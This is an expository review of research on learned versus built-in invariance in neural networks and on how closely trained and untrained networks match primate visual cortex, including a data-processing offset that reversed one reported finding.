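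Training rewards wide ranges but penalises wrong answers. If the images include both 6s and 9s, a range that includes half-turns would make the two digits hard to tell apart, so the range should stop widening before it reaches a half-turn. Because the same range applies to every image, the invariance extends to classes that the network has seen in only one orientation. It may extend too far, for instance to a symbol that was absent from training and whose orientation matters.

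The learner therefore needs no advance information about which invariances are useful, but it must be able to produce the transformations. This is simple for shifts and rotations of a picture but much harder for an object turning in depth. Bouchacourt and colleagues also point out that researchers had mostly tested methods for discovering symmetries on synthetic or artificially altered images.

### Whether enough data can replace a built-in symmetry

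If a network can learn an invariance from examples, a large enough network with enough data might not need it built in. Most careful tests of this come from physics and chemistry, where researchers know the symmetries exactly. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two kinds of transformer to predict how solid objects move and collide. One kind was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections in three dimensions, and the other was standard.

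The equivariant network needed less data, but the standard network did equally well when it trained for thousands of passes on a small dataset, with each example newly rotated and shifted every time. When both networks had plenty of data and used the same number of calculations, the equivariant network's error was about half the standard network's, across a thousandfold range in the amount of computation. According to the researchers' fitted curve, the standard network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. However, the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, so its practical advantage could be smaller when measured by computing time instead of the number of calculations.

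In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found an advantage that grew with scale. Their networks learned to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms from up to 34 million examples. The error fell in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation, so extra computation reduces the error more when γ is larger.

| Network | Built-in symmetry under rotation | γ | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
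|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Yes | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Yes | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Yes | 0.40 | 60% |

Training the unconstrained network on rotated copies did not raise its γ. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave a network to discover basic symmetries. But the three symmetrical networks differ more from one another than the weakest does from the unconstrained one. All three have the same rotational symmetry, so much of the gain must come from other features of their design, such as how richly they represent directions and groups of atoms.

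Designers disagree about whether to build equivariance into networks. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a trend away from doing so. Its main example is AlphaFold 3, a program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, which dropped the equivariant design of AlphaFold 2. In such projects, training on transformed copies of the data gave similar performance with simpler programs and less computation. The paper adds that these tasks involve a limited set of symmetries, including ones that transformers learn efficiently. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, reports mixed evidence on whether built-in symmetry helps even with small datasets, where one would expect it to help most.

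Part of the disagreement is about what the learner sees. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), an ordinary network trained on every orientation matched an equivariant one on the task, although its symmetry never became exact. The paper notes that nothing in an ordinary network's architecture extends a symmetry to orientations missing from its training. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that an ordinary network matched an equivariant one at every dataset size if it trained on transformed copies and averaged its answers over transformed copies of each test example. Averaging makes the final answer symmetrical even if the network is not. Both approaches rely on a programmer who knows the symmetry and can apply it to any example, whereas an animal that has seen a chair from only one side cannot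 transform that view into the others.

The physics results also apply only partly to vision. Those networks receive three-dimensional positions, so a rotation changes every example by the same rule, which is not true of the flat images that reach an eye. The results are therefore more relevant to shifts than to changes in viewpoint.

### People and networks with objects in unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of viewpoint in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They made computer images of 51 familiar objects, such as a violin and a lawnmower, both upright and turned to unusual angles. For each image, people and networks chose between two names.

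| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The five vision networks did badly on unusual poses, even though they had trained on very large collections of photographs, in one case 3.6 billion. The researchers chose nearly half of these poses because another network had failed to recognise them, which made the test somewhat unfair. But on the poses that the other network had recognised, the five averaged only 80%, while people with unlimited time were almost perfect.

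Gemini 1.5 Flash, which processes both images and text, did about as well as people, so an artificial system can recognise familiar objects in unusual poses. It is unclear why it did better than the other models. It may have trained on different images or made better use of the two names. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the lower scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

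People with only 40 milliseconds to view an image were about as accurate as the vision networks, but their errors did not support the idea that a quick glance works like a single pass through a network. Ollikka and colleagues measured how often two observers were right or wrong on the same images, compared with what their accuracy alone would predict. Two observers who are each 70% correct should agree on 58% of images by chance. If they agree on 79%, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, their score is 0.5. The networks agreed with one another significantly more than with people. Details tended to mislead the networks, as when they took a stretcher for a matchstick, while people made more mistakes when the overall shape was ambiguous.

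The effect of viewing time also complicates the idea that a fixed series of pooling steps produces tolerance to viewpoint. People improved greatly when viewing time increased from 40 to 150 milliseconds, which is long enough for signals to travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Alternatively, they might have needed the extra time to gather enough detail. In either case, some of their success may come from working out what an object is rather than from neurons that respond to it the same way from every viewpoint.

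A network can also be invariant to differences that matter to people. Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested this in 2023 with model metamers, which are artificial images or sounds that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a natural one. To make a metamer of a photograph of a dog, they started with noise and adjusted it until the activity in a chosen layer matched that for the photograph. The network then classified both as a dog. But when they matched a late layer, people and other networks often could not recognise the result.

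Each network had therefore learned some invariances of its own, along with any it shared with people. Tests with shifted or rotated objects cannot detect these unshared invariances, because they cover only changes the experimenter has thought of. Two networks could tolerate shifts equally well and still differ greatly in their other invariances. A network could also match a person on every such test while using quite different features.

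## How far untrained networks resemble visual cortex

A living brain has always had some experience, if only of its own retinal waves, so recordings cannot isolate the effects of wiring. But researchers can show an untrained network the same images as a monkey or a person and measure how closely its activity matches the brain's. A good match would suggest that the layout of cortical neurons' connections partly determines what they respond to. Several studies have reported surprisingly good matches, although in 2026 one researcher withdrew such a claim after finding that it depended on how he had processed the brain data.

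### Two ways of comparing a network with a brain

One method predicts the brain's responses from the network's. For each neuron, researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's units to the neuron's responses to one set of images, then use the same weights to predict its responses to other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. For people, the data usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and researchers predict the response of each voxel, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons.

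Such a fitted readout greatly helps the network predict neural responses. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, note that researchers typically use thousands of artificial units to predict each biological neuron, which risks overfitting. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* found that many trained networks predicted the brain about equally well even though they represented images in clearly different ways, and suggested that the usual methods may be too flexible.

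The other method, representational similarity analysis, requires no fitting. Researchers measure how much the network's responses differ for each pair of images and put the results in a table. They make a second table from the brain's responses, then check whether the two tables rank the pairs in a similar order. A common measure of dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns of activity, which gives 0 for patterns of the same shape and 2 for opposite ones.

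This measure can change greatly if some voxels respond more than others to every image. Suppose image A produces the responses 1, −1, 1 and −1 in four voxels. Image B produces the same pattern five times as strongly, and image C produces the reverse of A's pattern. Now suppose the first two voxels' responses to all three images each increase by 8.

| Pair of images | Dissimilarity without the offset | Dissimilarity with the offset |
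|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.12 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.58 |

Adding the offset makes A closer to C than to B, even though A matches B and is the opposite of C without it. A and C both produce weak responses, so the offset makes up most of their patterns. The offset therefore makes the table depend heavily on how strongly the brain responds to each image. A fitted readout works equally well with the offset, because it includes a constant for each voxel and increases that constant by 8.

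### Widening a random network

In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University used fitted readouts to compare untrained networks with visual cortex. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built untrained convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks, and increased the number of random features in the last layer of each by orders of magnitude. They then predicted the activity of V4 and IT neurons in macaques, and fMRI responses in early, middle and high-level visual areas in people.

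All three kinds of network improved somewhat with width, the convolutional ones far more than the others. Some of the convolutional networks rivalled a trained AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012, at predicting monkey IT. In people, the best untrained networks came close to the trained AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its score in the higher areas.

Kazemian's code page, *untrained models of visual cortex*, says the successful design combines spatial compression with an expansion in features. Each later layer covers the image with fewer positions but has more kinds of random filter. The compression resembles pooling, and the added filters probably make up for some of the lost positional detail by describing each region in more ways.

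Removing the step that sets negative responses to zero sharply reduced the convolutional networks' performance, and extra width no longer helped. Shuffling the pixels so that each filter sampled scattered points instead of a compact patch also reduced performance, and widening helped less. Neither change much altered the number of connections.

The second result suggests why the other architectures gained less. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same edge or surface, so even a random filter covering a small patch can pick up a local pattern. A random unit in a fully connected network mixes pixels from the whole image, and adding more units only produces more mixtures. A transformer's layers can also combine information from any part of the image, and with random weights they don't favour nearby patches. Kazemian and colleagues attribute the gap to the inductive biases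 of convolution, although their experiments do not isolate which feature of a transformer limits its gains.

A wider layer also gives a fitted readout more units to choose from, which could raise its score without making the network more like the brain. This cannot fully explain the result, since transformers and fully connected networks of the same width did worse. The researchers also found that they could reduce the convolutional networks' many features to far fewer combinations without losing much accuracy.

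Architecture seems to matter much less after training. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* found that trained convolutional networks and transformers predicted the brain about equally well when other factors were the same, and that the choice of training images made the largest difference. In networks trained on a simulated chick's surroundings, learning could also largely substitute for a deeper network's initial advantage.

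Searching for a good architecture can also be a kind of learning. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (Kuhn et al., 2025) describes an automatic search for designs that match the brain well with random weights. The resulting networks outscored even trained image classifiers on both kinds of comparison. Their weights were never trained, but the search used brain data to choose the designs, much as evolution selects among ways of wiring a brain. The result shows that good architectures exist, but gives little evidence of how well an unselected random network would match the brain.

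### Early and late visual areas

Random networks generally match early visual areas better than late ones. In a doctoral thesis chapter, Farahat (2025) reports that sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex. Kazemian and colleagues' human data show the same decline, but their monkey data do not.

A larger comparison also found that trained networks predict activity in monkey IT much better than untrained ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied 162 vision models, but also tested 79 untrained architectures. The correlation between predicted and actual IT activity averaged 0.355 for the trained networks and 0.162 for the untrained ones. The untrained networks also shared almost none of the features that tend to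 recur in trained networks. Many of those features correspond to kinds of object, such as animals or food.

The two studies, which share an author (Bonner), have compatible results. Mahner and colleagues used standard architectures at their usual width, and they reduced each network's activity to 50 dimensions before predicting the neurons' responses. If random networks do well because they have a huge number of features, that reduction would remove much of their advantage. The typical untrained network is therefore a poor model of IT, even if a specially designed one can be fairly good.

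A little learning can improve such a network considerably. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built an 11-layer network with fixed edge detectors, so it could learn only how to combine their outputs. Each layer found the combinations that varied most across a set of photographs, without labels or error signals from later layers. After only 1,000 photographs, the network predicted responses in human high-level visual cortex much better than an untrained copy.

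The researchers also tested whether people could recognise what the network's features had in common. For one feature at a time, volunteers saw 24 images that all excited it strongly or all excited it weakly, then chose which of two further groups matched. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Learning in the last layer only | 60% |
| Untrained | 68% |
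| Learning in every layer, 10,000 photographs without labels | 87% |
| Conventional training on all of ImageNet | 96% |

The untrained network's score shows that its architecture alone produced some features that people can recognise. Adding learning only at the end did not help, so the improvement depended on learning at every stage.

Not every study finds that training helps in late areas. Truzzi and Cusack reported in *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* (2020) that AlexNet matched human IT better with random weights than after training. But Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues reported in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting* that nine architectures all predicted responses to 62 object images well once trained and fitted. Both studies used dissimilarity tables, so differences in how the researchers prepared the data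 could have contributed to the disagreement.

*How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition* found that networks with random weights predicted responses in four mouse visual areas as well as trained networks did. The study suggests that object recognition may be the wrong task for modelling mouse vision. If so, the equal scores do not mean that experience has little effect on mouse neurons.

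### An advantage that came from an offset

Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher in Switzerland, reported that an untrained network can match V1 better than a trained one. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), he compared dissimilarity tables for small convolutional networks with fMRI data from three people who had viewed 720 images of objects. An untrained network scored 0.053 for alignment with V1, and the same network trained to classify images scored 0.022. The trained network aligned better with object-selective cortex.

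*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) later traced the V1 result to an offset like the one in the four-voxel example. Leutenegger had adjusted each voxel's responses to average zero over the whole experiment, which lasted many scanning sessions. But all 720 images came from a single session, in which some voxels happened to respond more than usual and others less. The responses to every image therefore shared a pattern unrelated to what the image showed.

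He then repeated the comparison in three ways and added a second set of fMRI data, the Natural Scenes Dataset, with eight people and 515 images. The table gives the untrained network's score minus the trained network's.

| Treatment of the voxels' responses | 720 objects, three people | Natural scenes, eight people |
|---|---|---|
| Left as measured | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Adjusted over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
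| Adjusted within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The natural scenes were spread over 30 sessions, so adjusting over the whole experiment was enough to remove the shared pattern. Before loading the unadjusted scene data, Leutenegger predicted that leaving the pattern in would give the untrained network an advantage. It did in all eight people, which is good evidence that he had found the cause.

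With the shared pattern left in, the brain's and the networks' tables largely reflected how strongly each image drove a response. Response strength affected the untrained network's table more than the trained network's, so the untrained network's table looked more like the brain's. But the untrained network was hardly any better than the trained one at matching which images produced strong responses in the brain. When Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength from the tables, the untrained network's advantage fell from +0.116 to −0.009.

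With a fitted readout, which ignores such offsets, the trained network did better than the untrained one in all eight people. In one version of this test, the correlation with V1 responses averaged 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. A much simpler model, which recorded only brightness and local contrast in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid (32 numbers per image), scored higher than both, at 0.417. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* (Mendki, Srivastava and Soni, 2026) likewise reports that hand-designed models can still resemble V1 more closely than deep networks.

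Some of Leutenegger's results remain unexplained. In the data on 720 objects, the untrained network kept a small advantage under a different distance measure that the offset cannot affect. He also reports that 24 of his 88 advance predictions failed. The case against untrained networks having a general advantage at V1 is still strong, because none of 28 analyses of the natural scenes with their standard adjustment favoured the untrained network.

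The reversal also casts doubt on *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), which reported that a single pass through the training images reduced a network's resemblance to V1 by 25% to 90%. That study compared dissimilarity tables for 720 images from the same collection, so the same kind of offset may have affected its results.

Kazemian and colleagues' results do not depend on the offset, because they used fitted readouts and, according to Kazemian's code page, adjusted the human responses within each session. Their finding that untrained networks approach a trained one in early visual cortex also fits Leutenegger's readout scores, where the untrained network scored 87% as high as the trained one.

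The new work does weaken the interpretation of that finding. If 32 measurements of brightness and contrast can score higher than a trained network at V1, a random network may score well there simply because it preserves a rough map of brightness and contrast. Convolution with pooling would preserve such a map more easily than a random mixture of the whole image, which might partly explain why convolutional networks score higher than fully connected ones in early areas.

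The simple model did worse than both networks in object-selective cortex, so this explanation is less convincing for Kazemian and colleagues' results in higher areas and in monkey IT. Leutenegger also used networks of ordinary width, and for V1 he examined only an early layer. He therefore did not test whether adding many random features makes a network more like the brain.

### Resemblance is not invariance

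Resemblance to visual cortex and invariance are separate properties of a network. A perfect model of V1 simple cells would respond very differently when an edge moves slightly, because the cells themselves do. A network that outputs only the average brightness of an image would be invariant to many changes in the image, but it would not resemble cortex.

A good score is more informative in IT, where neurons are more tolerant. Kazemian and colleagues used monkey recordings from a 2015 experiment by Najib Majaj and colleagues, who varied the position, size and angle of the objects. But a fitted readout can learn separate weights for units that respond to an object on the left and units that respond to it on the right, so it can predict a tolerant neuron's responses even if no unit in the network is tolerant. To test whether the network supplies the tolerance, researchers would have to fit the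 readout with an object in one position and predict the neuron's response to it in another.

Kazemian and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on their network's features to recognise kinds of scene, such as kitchens or beaches. It did far worse than one using a trained AlexNet, which is another reason for caution. Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, argue more generally that the usual scores may be enough to identify models that predict brain activity, but that claims about shared computations need stronger evidence.

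### Tolerant units in random networks

In 2021, Seungdae Baek and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology reported that some units in an untrained AlexNet with random weights responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, and that a classifier using these units could detect faces. Other units preferred various non-face objects. In 2022, Jeonghwan Cheon, Baek and Se-Bum Paik reported that units of this kind kept their preference when the position, size or viewpoint of the object changed.

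These findings are more relevant to invariance than the brain scores are. The networks had not been trained on any images, so any tolerance in a single unit must have come from the architecture and the random weights.

Cheon and colleagues propose that tolerance to viewpoint arises by chance. Suppose units in one layer each respond to an object from a particular angle, and a unit in the next layer has random connections to them. If its connections from the units for several angles happen to be strong, it will respond to the object from all of those angles. The researchers found this pattern of connections in their untrained networks.

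An untrained network can have many units that, by chance, have strong connections for several views of the same object. Suppose a unit's connection for each view is independently strong or weak with equal probability. The chance that a unit has strong connections for all five views of a chair is 1 in 32, so a layer of 40,000 units, about the size of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, would contain about 1,250 such units. The chance that a unit also has weak connections for all five views of a table is 1 in 1,024, so the layer would contain about 39 units that meet both conditions.

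However, the brain would need some way to find those 39 units. The experimenters identified selective units by showing the network many pictures whose categories they knew, and their classifiers learned from labelled examples. An animal that has seen a new chair from only one side cannot tell which of the units now responding will keep responding when it walks around the chair, and most will not. To find the tolerant ones, it would have to see the chair from other sides and know that it was the same chair, which is the problem the trace rule addresses. Random wiring might give such a rule a useful starting point, since strengthening a few units that are already tolerant is easier than building tolerance from nothing.

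A unit may also prefer faces to chairs or flowers just because it responds to a rough arrangement of light and dark. Pictures of faces tend to have similar outlines, with dark areas in similar places, and matching the pictures for average brightness and contrast would not remove this similarity. Such a unit might help a newborn notice faces, but it could not tell one person from another or recognise the same person after a turn of the head.

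An untrained AlexNet tolerates changes in position because weight sharing and pooling are built into its architecture. Cortex, however, may not share weights. If each position had its own random weights, a unit pooling over several positions would combine detectors for unrelated patterns and would probably lose much of its tolerance to position.

Evidence from monkeys fits a limited version of the proposal. Monkeys raised without seeing faces lacked the usual face regions, but in other studies such monkeys could still detect faces. Scattered neurons that happen to prefer faces might be enough for detection, while experience might be needed to gather them into a region and make them more selective. Recordings from individual IT neurons in newborn monkeys could show whether these scattered neurons exist and how far they tolerate changes in position, size and viewpoint.
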